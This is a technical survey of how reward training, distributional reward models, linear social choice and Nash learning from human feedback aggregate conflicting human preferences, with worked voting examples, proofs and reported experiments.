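The condition fails when a response matters far more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content. If these richer users make up 80% of the total, and seeing the information lowers the utility of each by 1 unit while raising that of each low-income student by 10, then including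 it raises average utility by 1.2 units. Reward training still teaches the chatbot to omit the information, because 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out.

Reward training can fail even where majority voting would pick the best response, as a second example from the same paper shows. Response $a$ has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, $b$ has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and $c$ has a utility of 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. Majority votes rank the responses in the same order, but $b$ has a Borda score of 0.65 and $a$ only 0.60. Reward training therefore picks $b$, which has less than half the average utility of $a$, even though 60% of people prefer $a$.

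Both examples follow from how the Borda count treats strength of feeling. It scores a response by the fraction of rivals that each person places below it, so a gap between utilities of 3 and 10 matters only if another response falls between them. If a person's utilities are roughly bell-shaped, differences at the extremes have little effect on the score. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that it can also protect against a small group with extreme demands. No method can always recover average utility from comparisons, because comparisons do not record how much anyone cares.

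### Near-duplicate responses

Extra refusals widened B's lead in the 60/40 example, but extra copies of A remove it. With three copies of A, each copy and B have equal Borda scores. With four, each copy ties with the other three and beats B and C by 60% to 40%, for a score of 0.54. B loses to all four copies and beats C unanimously, for a score of 0.52. The winner changes from B to A, although nobody has changed their mind and the developer has added only duplicates.

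This problem is more likely with language models than in elections. Halpern and colleagues note that a model tends to produce many variants of a few basic answers, and that paraphrases are harder to filter out with software than exact copies. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) formally defined robustness to approximate clones. A method is robust if, when a response very close to an existing one is added, the two get nearly equal scores and all existing scores change only slightly. They proved that standard reward training does not meet this requirement.

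Their remedy gives each response $y$ a weight $w(y)$. Imagine a space containing all possible responses, with similar ones close together. The weight of $y$ is the fraction of that space lying closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data, so responses in a crowded region share its weight. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,p(y \succ z)\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

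The second term penalizes large scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method ranks responses by weighted Borda score, in which each rival counts according to its weight. If the four copies of A share a third of the total weight, and B and C have a third each, B wins again. The weighted and standard methods coincide when the data already cover the space evenly.

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on responses to a single prompt, "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave the highest average score to romance at first, then to art after the researchers added near-duplicates to the dataset. The weighted method's averages barely changed. The test shows that the effect can persist in neural network training with only one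 comparison per response. It doesn't show how common the effect is, since the researchers designed the case to demonstrate it and used no human annotators.

The weighted method also depends on the chosen measure of distance. Its guarantee assumes that preferences change gradually as responses move apart. "Take 50 mg" and "take 500 mg" differ by one character, so a measure based on wording might treat them as near-copies even when one is safe and the other dangerous. An eccentric response can also receive a large weight just because nothing else resembles it. Procaccia and colleagues got similar results in the Paris test with several choices of space, but they suggest trying other weighting schemes. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, had earlier proposed correcting the Borda count's sensitivity to clones with weights that depend on the voters' preferences.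 This avoids judging similarity from the text.

### Reward models that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator was applying. They propose *Distributional Preference Learning*, which keeps the usual comparisons but gives each response a range of scores instead of a single number.

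One version assigns response $y$ a normal distribution with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. When an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. A wide range is meant to reflect conflicting judgments, not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as comparisons accumulate.

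The researchers first tried the method on an artificial problem in which each response is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility is $a$. From 0.8 upward, a hidden coin flip makes the utility either $2a$ or 0. Average utility is therefore always $a$, which is highest at 1. The Borda score rises to about 0.9 as $a$ approaches 0.8, then drops to 0.45 when $a$ reaches 0.8. An ordinary reward model trained on the comparisons closely followed the Borda score, as the theorem predicts. The distributional models gave wide ranges to the responses affected by the coin flip.

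The second experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to elicit bad behavior, so reward models could infer the criterion from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. Its labels agreed with the human ones 63% of the time when both used the same criterion. The researchers then fine-tuned reward models from Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and tested them on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt came with one safe and one unsafe response.

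| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the unsafe response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
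| Ten scores, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse models score each response by the bottom 1% of its range, which lowers the scores of responses that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. The best of these models ranked the unsafe response higher in 25 of the 187 cases, compared with 47 for the standard model trained on the same labels. Without risk aversion, both distributional models did worse than the standard one, so recording disagreement was not enough by itself.

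The method also detected when the data mixed criteria. The researchers measured the share of variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. For the normal-distribution models, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. A developer could treat such a drop as a warning that a dataset combines conflicting standards, even if nobody recorded which standard applied to which label.

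The researchers tested the reward models only on choosing between two existing responses and did not train a chatbot on the scores. They also deliberately mixed the two criteria evenly, whereas real annotators usually disagree in less orderly ways.

Risk aversion makes sense for jailbreaks because a harmful answer is worse than an unhelpful refusal. How to apply it is less clear in the Pell Grant case. If leaving the information out is the baseline, the worst result of including it is a loss of 1 unit for a richer student. If including it is the baseline, the worst result of leaving it out is a loss of 10 units for a poorer student. Every student makes the same choice under either description, so a cautious developer can't tell from the comparisons which worst case to avoid.

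## Proofs that trained reward models can overrule unanimous and majority preferences

A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so it can't set each score freely, although the Borda result assumes it can. Adjusting the parameters to correct one comparison changes others, and the best overall fit can reverse even a unanimous preference.

### One set of weights for every response

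Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a simple reward model with this limitation. Each response $y$ has a fixed list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(y)$, and training chooses a single weight vector $\theta$:

$$r_\theta(y) = \theta\cdot\phi(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta_j\,\phi_j(y).$$

Halpern and colleagues note that some developers build reward models this way. These developers remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, use the remaining layers to compute the features, and train a new linear layer on the comparisons. Many others train the features as well.

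A linear model can produce only some rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with a single feature, equal to 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight in the reverse order, so the model cannot produce the other four possible rankings. Ge and colleagues call the study of voting under this restriction linear social choice.

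The proofs concern whether the fitted scores have two properties. Pareto optimality, the Pareto condition from Arrow's theorem, requires $y$ to score higher than $z$ if every annotator prefers $y$ to $z$. Pairwise majority consistency requires the fitted scores to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

Reward training can violate majority consistency even when every score is free. In the 60/40 example, majorities rank A over B over C, but the fitted scores put B first. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) had already shown that a broad family of such models doesn't always follow the majority, although the Bradley–Terry model with free scores does respect unanimous preferences. A linear reward model can violate both majority and unanimous preferences.

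Ge and colleagues consider any method that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{y\neq z} n_{y\succ z}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(z)-r_\theta(y)\big),$$

where $n_{y\succ z}$ is the number of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. The loss function $\ell$ must fall below $\ell(0)$ somewhere, and must be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. They proved that every such method violates both properties for some set of responses and annotators. The Bradley–Terry loss, $\ell(t)=\log(1+e^t)$, meets these conditions, as do the hinge and exponential losses common in machine learning. The theorem assumes that the developer has every annotator's complete ranking, so more labels from the same people wouldn't prevent the failure.

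### A worked counterexample

The proof starts with three responses with features $a=(2,1)$, $b=(1,1)$ and $c=(0,0)$. Suppose two-thirds of the annotators rank $a$ over $b$ over $c$, and the rest rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when $a$ scores 0.94, $b$ scores 0.47 and $c$ scores 0. Only the weights $\theta=(0.47,\,0)$ give these scores, so the fitted model's scores don't depend on the second feature.

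The next step adds a slightly shifted copy of each response. In the table, the majority's scores come from the weights $(1,3)$ and the minority's from $(-1,0)$. Refitting the model to all six responses gives weights of about $(0.42,\,0.09)$.

| Response | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| $a'$ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
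| $b$ | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| $b'$ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| $c$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c'$ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

Every annotator prefers $c'$ to $c$, but the model scores $c$ higher. This is the only unanimous pair, and the model agrees with the majority on the other 14. The model also violates majority consistency, because the weights $(1,3)$ would have matched the majority on all 15 pairs.

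The cause is the spacing of the scores. Twelve of the 15 comparisons involve responses with very different features, and the model fits the votes on them best when it places $b$ about halfway between $c$ and $a$. Ranking $c'$ above $c$ requires the second weight to be more than twice the first, which would put $b$ more than three-quarters of the way from $c$ to $a$. That would fit the twelve comparisons worse and improve the fit on $c$ and $c'$ only slightly, because their features are almost the same. Two answers that differ only in a drug dose could form such a pair if the features barely reflect the difference.

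The published proof mistakenly gives the majority the weights $(1,1)$, under which $c'$ would score below $c$. Nasipuri and colleagues pointed out this slip and said it could be corrected. With the shift used here, any weights $(1,t)$ with $t>2$ produce the intended ranking, so the theorem still holds.

The reversal doesn't depend on unanimity. If only 95% of annotators preferred $c'$ to $c$, the data would push the model even less toward ranking $c'$ higher. The effect on behavior is modest in this example. With a penalty weight of $\beta=0.1$, policy training would make $c$ about 1.5 times as likely relative to $c'$ as before, and both would be rare because they have the lowest scores. However, shifting $a'$ by a small enough amount in the direction used for $c'$ would put the reversal at the top of the ranking.

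Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the situation to a limited budget. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction raises the loss, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Comparisons that are numerous or involve very different features most influence how training uses those small weights. The researchers produced the same kind of reversal with one annotator and three responses by fixing the length of the weight vector.

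### Majority labels and a rule that respects both properties

Ge and colleagues proved that training only on majority labels guarantees majority consistency in the linear model for every non-decreasing loss that falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere. But they proved that no method using only the majorities' choices can guarantee Pareto optimality.

Their proof uses nine responses with four features. Eight of the responses have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest. The ninth, $c^*$, has a value of 1/5 on every feature, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. A linear model's score for $c^*$ is at most four-fifths of the largest absolute value among its weights, while one of the other eight responses scores that full absolute value, so every linear model ranks some response above $c^*$. For each response that a model could rank above $c^*$, Ge and colleagues found five annotators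 who all prefer $c^*$ to that response and whose majority preferences are the same as before. A developer who knows only the majority preferences can't rule out that the annotators are such a group.

Ge and colleagues' solution, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, considers only rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it chooses the one that wins the most pairwise majority votes. It then keeps first place fixed, fills second place in the same way, and continues down the list. In the six-response example, it returns the majority's ranking, with $c'$ above $c$. The rule satisfies both properties, and raising the winner in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

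The rule has two drawbacks. It can produce the same ranking for two separate groups of annotators but a different one when it combines their preferences. It also determines only the order of the responses, whereas policy training depends on the gaps between their scores, so a developer would need another way to choose those gaps.

Its guarantee also depends on the strong assumption that each annotator's ranking is linear in the model's features. Any annotator's ranking respects all the unanimous preferences, so this assumption ensures that at least one available ranking does too. If annotators care about something the features omit, no such ranking may exist. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule then can't fill even the first place, so it returns nothing.

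They propose adding a correction $s_y$ to each response's score, so that $r(y)=\theta\cdot\phi(y)+s_y$. Their method finds the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference and the majority preferences, leaving out some majority preferences if they form a cycle. This works for any profile. But the corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so a new response has to be scored by $\theta$ alone. A second version therefore also penalizes $\theta$ for the comparisons it gets wrong without the corrections.

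### Larger models and more balanced comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy showed that more flexible reward models, using polynomials of any fixed degree $k$, can still violate both properties. Their counterexample needs only two features, three annotators with linear preferences, and $k(k+1)+2$ responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They place the responses so that only one polynomial of that degree achieves the lowest loss, then add a near-copy of one response that every annotator prefers to the original but the polynomial scores lower. They also proved that neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two can violate Pareto optimality, given suitable limits on their parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

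Each proof fixes the model's size first and then constructs a dataset on which the model fails. A polynomial of high enough degree could assign scores freely to the items in any one of those datasets, and would then respect unanimous preferences. The proofs therefore show that size alone can't guarantee success on every dataset, but they don't show that a large model will fail on a particular dataset.

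Better features don't remove disagreement either. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{lost detail}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big)\big]}_{\text{conflict no single score can fit}}.$$

Here $p$ is the actual share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and $p_\phi$ is that share averaged over responses with identical features. In the paper's example, two-thirds of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two-thirds $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two-thirds $y_3$ to $y_1$. A single feature that has the same value for $y_1$ and $y_3$ hides the cycle, and the entire excess loss of 0.057 per comparison counts as lost detail. A second feature separates all three responses, but equal scores still fit best, so the same 0.057 now counts as conflict.

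In general, adding features can't raise the lowest achievable total if all the earlier information is kept, because the reward model doesn't have to use them. Where the total rose with added detail in Dong and colleagues' tests, the way they fitted or restricted the scores must have caused the rise.

They also analyzed repeated rounds in which a developer updates the features and the reward, then samples more of the high-scoring responses. Neither part of the loss is guaranteed to shrink, and the process can settle only when every response in the data has the same score. This analysis doesn't cover ordinary training of features and weights on one fixed dataset.

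Hollender and Kraiczy had more success by changing the comparisons. In a linear model, a comparison enters the loss only through the difference between the two responses' features. The direction of that difference determines which response each annotator prefers, and its length affects the comparison's influence on the fit. If the differences cover all directions equally and have the same length, training satisfies Pareto optimality even for pairs that are absent from the data. The proof requires at least two annotators with different weight directions and a convex loss that never decreases, is bounded below, and rises smoothly at zero.

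Among weight vectors of equal length, each annotator's part of the loss falls as the vector turns toward that annotator's own weights. Suppose the fitted weights went against a direction that every annotator favors. Adding some of that direction, while keeping the length the same, would turn the vector toward every annotator's weights and reduce the total loss. The original weights therefore couldn't have been the best fit.

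Developers can rescale the differences to equal length, but covering all directions evenly may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough. Majority consistency can still fail under these ideal conditions, contrary to Dong and colleagues' summary of the paper. Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that majority consistency is always desirable. With two opposed groups, it would force the model to switch entirely from one group's weights to the other's when the first group's share fell below 50%, though a gradual change might be better.

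### How often it happens with real preferences

Halpern and colleagues think perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice and value the condition mainly as a minimum standard. Unanimity also becomes rarer as the number of annotators grows, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured reversals using rankings that Google DeepMind collected for its Habermas Machine, an AI system meant to help groups find common ground. The members of each five-person group had ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. The researchers sampled either 100 or 500 of these ranking exercises, computed up to 768 features per statement with a general-purpose language model, and fitted linear rewards. The table compares Bradley–Terry training with the second version of their method, using $\theta$ alone. The majority columns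 leave out unanimous pairs.

| Topics | Features | Bradley–Terry: unanimous pairs reversed | Bradley–Terry: majority pairs reversed | Their method: unanimous pairs reversed | Their method: majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 14.9% | 36.5% | 13.7% | 32.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.7% | 29.0% | 5.9% | 17.3% |
| 500 | 150 | 8.3% | 31.4% | 9.3% | 28.2% |
| 500 | 500 | 3.3% | 26.4% | 5.1% | 16.1% |
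| 500 | 768 | 2.2% | 22.7% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Reversals of unanimous preferences therefore occur outside constructed cases, and they become less common as the number of features grows. The overall error rates imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, but only among five people, so some might not be unanimous in a larger group. The new method did much better with all 768 features, but with 150 or 500 it reversed more unanimous pairs than Bradley–Terry training did.

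The linear form can't explain most of the Bradley–Terry errors in the last row, since the other method found linear weights that reversed only 1.4% of all pairs. Some of the majority reversals would probably occur even with free scores, as in the 60/40 example. The fitting procedure may also have contributed, since the researchers limited every weight to between −1 and 1 and stopped the Bradley–Terry fit after at most 100 steps. Hollender and Kraiczy's one-annotator example shows that restricting the weights can cause reversals by itself.

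The experiments also tested each reward on the comparisons used to fit it, so the method's low error rates may not carry over to new statements. The figures also don't apply directly to reward models whose features change during training. A developer could check such a model by counting how often it reverses a preference that several annotators all shared. Datasets like InstructGPT's, where most comparisons were judged by only one contractor, don't contain enough repeated judgments for this check.

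## Training a model to win pairwise votes, in theory and in training runs

Reward training reduces comparisons to one score per response, and no set of scores can represent a Condorcet cycle. Other methods skip the scores and train a policy to win pairwise votes against any rival policy. The ideal result of this training is a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s.

### The game behind a maximal lottery

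The majority margin of response $y$ over response $z$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ minus the share who prefer $z$:

$$M(y,z) = p(y \succ z) - p(z \succ y).$$

In the 45/35/20 profile, A beats B by 0.30, B beats C by 0.60, and C beats A by 0.10.

Imagine two players who each pick a response without seeing the other's choice. If they pick $y$ and $z$, the first player gains $M(y,z)$ and the second loses the same amount, which makes this a zero-sum game. Players may choose at random. A maximal lottery is a distribution $p$ that never loses on average, whatever the opponent picks:

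$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,z) \;\geq\; 0 \quad\text{for every response } z.$$

John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that at least one such distribution exists. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

In the 45/35/20 profile, every response loses to another, and a mixture of two responses loses to whichever of the two beats the other, so the lottery must use all three. The lottery scores zero on average against itself, and no reply can score more than zero against it, so each of the three replies must score zero. An opponent who replies B gains 0.60 against C and loses 0.30 against A, so A must be twice as likely as C. An opponent who replies C gains 0.10 against A and loses 0.60 against B, so A must be six times as likely as B. The probabilities are therefore 0.6 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.3 for C.

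| Rival | Lottery's average share of the vote |
|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 50% + 0.1 × 35% + 0.3 × 55% = 50% |
| B | 0.6 × 65% + 0.1 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 50% |
| C | 0.6 × 45% + 0.1 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 50% |

B has the highest Borda score in this profile but the lowest probability in the lottery. In the 60/40 profile, where the full answer A is the Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery picks A every time.

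### Origins and properties

Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and credit Peter Fishburn with developing it systematically in 1984. Others later rediscovered it under new names. In 2015 Dudík and colleagues called it the von Neumann winner in work on dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins.

A maximal lottery always selects a Condorcet winner if one exists. It also ignores exact copies, so ten identical refusals together get the probability that one would have had. If two groups of people separately arrive at the same lottery, merging them doesn't change it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) also cites a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt, under which maximal lotteries are the only rule to meet probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions. The theorem avoids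 Arrow's impossibility because it doesn't require collective preferences to be transitive.

The protection against irrelevant options is limited. Removing the refusal from the 60/40 profile leaves A the winner, as it should. But removing C from the 45/35/20 profile raises A's probability from 60% to 100% and lowers B's from 10% to zero, although no voter has changed their mind about A versus B.

Adding a near-copy of a response can also change the lottery, however close the copy is to the original. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer A to B, so the lottery always picks A. The developer then adds B′, a slightly reworded B, and 2% of the annotators who preferred A to B prefer B′ to A, which gives B′ a majority over A. If a majority also prefers B′ to B, the lottery now always picks B′.

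### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turned this game into a training method for language models, known as NLHF. The method starts with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers one to the other. The researchers built it by prompting a language model to pick the better of two summaries, then training it further on human comparisons. Because the preference model doesn't score responses separately, it can represent all three majorities in a cycle. NLHF's ideal output also doesn't depend on how often the developer sampled each response, whereas in reward training those frequencies can change which response wins. On a test set of summaries, the preference model agreed with human labels about 78% of the time at its best, compared with 76% for a reward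 model of the same size.

The next step is to define the game between policies. Let $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that a response from policy $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. The regularized game adds a KL penalty for each player:

$$\mathcal{P}_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

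Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that, without the penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery if annotators who are indifferent between two responses choose at random.

The penalty makes the outcome less extreme. If the reference model in the 60/40 profile produces the three responses equally often, the equilibrium at $\beta = 0.1$ gives A 64% of the time, B 31% and C 5%. At $\beta = 0.01$ it gives A almost every time.

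The obvious way to find the equilibrium is self-play, in which a policy learns to beat its own current responses. In a cycle this can go round forever: a policy that mostly produces A learns to produce C, then B, then A again. The average over all rounds approaches the equilibrium, but a developer would have to store many old policies to use that average. The researchers' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference model. With a step size of $\eta$, each round computes

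$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\mathcal{P}(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

The first formula pulls the policy back toward the reference model. The second raises the probability of responses that do well against the blend. With suitably shrinking steps, the latest policy itself converges, and after $T$ rounds its KL divergence from the equilibrium $\pi^*$ satisfies

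$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T) \leq \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

This guarantee is weak at the settings used in practice. Munos and colleagues trained with $\beta = 0.008$ for 10,000 steps, which gives a bound of about 12.5, too loose to show that a policy is near equilibrium. The proof also assumes that training can set every response's probability exactly, but they trained a neural network one gradient step at a time and blended the two policies word by word.

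### Self-play as a Borda count with changing rivals

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) showed that one learner is enough, because both players in the game face the same problem. Its method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), samples several responses from the current policy, compares them with one another, and rewards each according to the share of comparisons it wins.

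That reward is a Borda score computed against the policy's own responses. In the 60/40 profile, A's win rate against the current policy exceeds B's by $0.1 - 0.5c$, where $c$ is the probability of a refusal. If the policy initially produces all three responses equally often, B's share first grows relative to A's. Refusals become rarer because they win least often. Once they fall below 20%, A's share grows relative to B's in every round. Standard reward training, which scores responses once against a fixed set of alternatives, stops at the stage where B leads. Swamy and colleagues note that ordinary RLHF or DPO might also reach the equilibrium on average if the developer kept collecting comparisons of the latest policy's responses.

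The researchers tested SPO on choices among three options with cyclic preferences and on simulated robots, but not on language models. In the three-option tests, SPO found the lottery almost exactly, while the reward-based method usually settled on a single option. When they randomly reversed some preferences, SPO did noticeably worse than the reward-based method on some of the robot tasks. SPO used the raw preferences, so it had no reward model to average out random errors.

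Later work has mostly tried to make the latest policy converge, and converge faster. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), existing algorithms either guarantee only that the average policy converges or add a penalty that keeps each policy close to the previous one. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, 2025) proved that if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability, an algorithm that predicts the opponent's next move converges without any penalty, eventually at an exponential rate. The 45/35/20 profile meets this condition, but the 60/40 profile doesn't. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) considers which comparisons to collect. The total shortfall of one of its algorithms grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas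 an earlier bound grew with the square root.

The Best-of-Nash method in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) samples $N$ responses to a prompt from an unmodified language model, has a preference model compare every pair, computes the equilibrium among them, and draws the reply from it. On a summarization dataset, it matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. The researchers also proved that no policy can exploit the result by more than a multiple of $\varepsilon\,\mathcal{C}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's error and $\mathcal{C}$ measures how well the original model covers the possible responses. $\mathcal{C}$ equals one divided by the probability of the least likely response, which is 3 for three equally likely responses but enormous for free text, so the bound is too large to be useful for an ordinary chatbot.

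### Training runs

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran the most direct test of the theory. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to name a favorite color, using 2,048 artificial comparisons from a population in which 60% ranked blue over red over green and 40% ranked red over green over blue. This is the 60/40 profile with colors in place of answers. RLHF produced a model that almost always output red, the Borda winner, while SPO produced one that almost always output blue, the Condorcet winner. When the researchers removed green, both methods produced blue. When the preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, SPO produced each color about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green, which had no more support than the others.

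Both theories therefore hold in a real neural network, at least for three one-word answers and preferences that the experimenters wrote. The test doesn't show whether a preference model can estimate the margins between long responses well enough to find the right lottery.

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, starting each policy from the same supervised model. The preference and reward models each had 3 billion parameters and learned from about 93,000 human comparisons. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. The table shows how the results varied with the opponent used in training.

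| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against the RLHF policy |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (starting model only) | 14.8% |

The best Nash-MD policy also beat each of the other 12 policies in the study. The policy trained only against the starting model did badly, perhaps because it learned to exploit that one opponent's weaknesses. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which an equilibrium policy may be more robust but keeping the opponent close to the original data may have some benefit.

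The 59.8% is less impressive than it looks. It is the best result among a dozen variants, and the drop to 51.9% at the next setting suggests that results varied between training runs by more than the sampling error of about two percentage points. The researchers also used a weaker KL penalty for NLHF than for RLHF. They say the experiments illustrate how to implement the method and don't show that it is superior.

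*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tested a practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, another game-based method. In each of three rounds, the model being trained wrote several responses to each prompt, and the researchers added one from GPT-4o. GPT-4o rated all the responses, and the researchers used DPO to update the model on pairs with a large gap in ratings. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of AI-judged comparisons, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. Replacing GPT-4o with open models as raters kept 62% of the gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral.

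These gains are not evidence for the equilibrium. The practical method gives each response a single rating, so preferences within a round can't form a cycle, and Tsai and colleagues state that the theory's guarantees don't apply to it. Leaving out GPT-4o's responses lowered scores by at least 6 points, which suggests that part of the gain came from imitating GPT-4o, which was also the judge. They also report that SimPO, which isn't based on a game, had brought a similar Llama model to 44.7% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, and that INPO, which is based on one, had reached 42.6%. The starting models and judges differed, so these figures don't show which method is better.

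### What an AI judge's win rate shows about a divided public

A 60% win rate from an AI judge means that the judge preferred one policy's responses on about 60% of the prompts, not that 60% of people prefer that policy. Suppose that on every prompt in a test, 60% of the public prefers a full answer and 40% prefers an answer with warnings. A judge that shares the majority's taste would give the policy that always answers in full a win rate of 100%, and a judge that shares the minority's taste would give it 0%, so neither win rate would show the 60/40 split.

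A policy trained to equilibrium against a single judge learns what that judge prefers. To find out how a policy serves people who disagree, researchers would have to ask many people about the same prompts and report the results for each prompt separately. Neither Munos and colleagues nor Tsai and colleagues had people judge the trained policies.

AI judges also produce cycles of their own. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers, reports inconsistent judgments in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *ELSPR* (2025) attributes such cycles to answers that are nearly equal in quality and to those that are each best by a different criterion. A lottery based on such a cycle would randomize because the judge was inconsistent, even if the public agreed.

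### A bare majority can take everything

If 51% of people prefer A to B and there are no other options, the maximal lottery picks A every time. Liu and colleagues proved that NLHF without a penalty mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. In that case, if no pair is exactly tied, it mixes at least three responses.

They present this as good for minorities, because a Condorcet winner is unlikely under their Luce model. But that unlikelihood, like their result on cycles, depends on a small panel judging a great many responses. With a larger panel, the policy can still collapse to one response.

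Even when the lottery mixes options, its probabilities don't match the sizes of the groups. In the 45/35/20 profile, B is the first choice of 35% of people but gets a probability of 10%, while C is the first choice of 20% and gets 30%. Giving minorities a proportionate share requires a method designed for that purpose.

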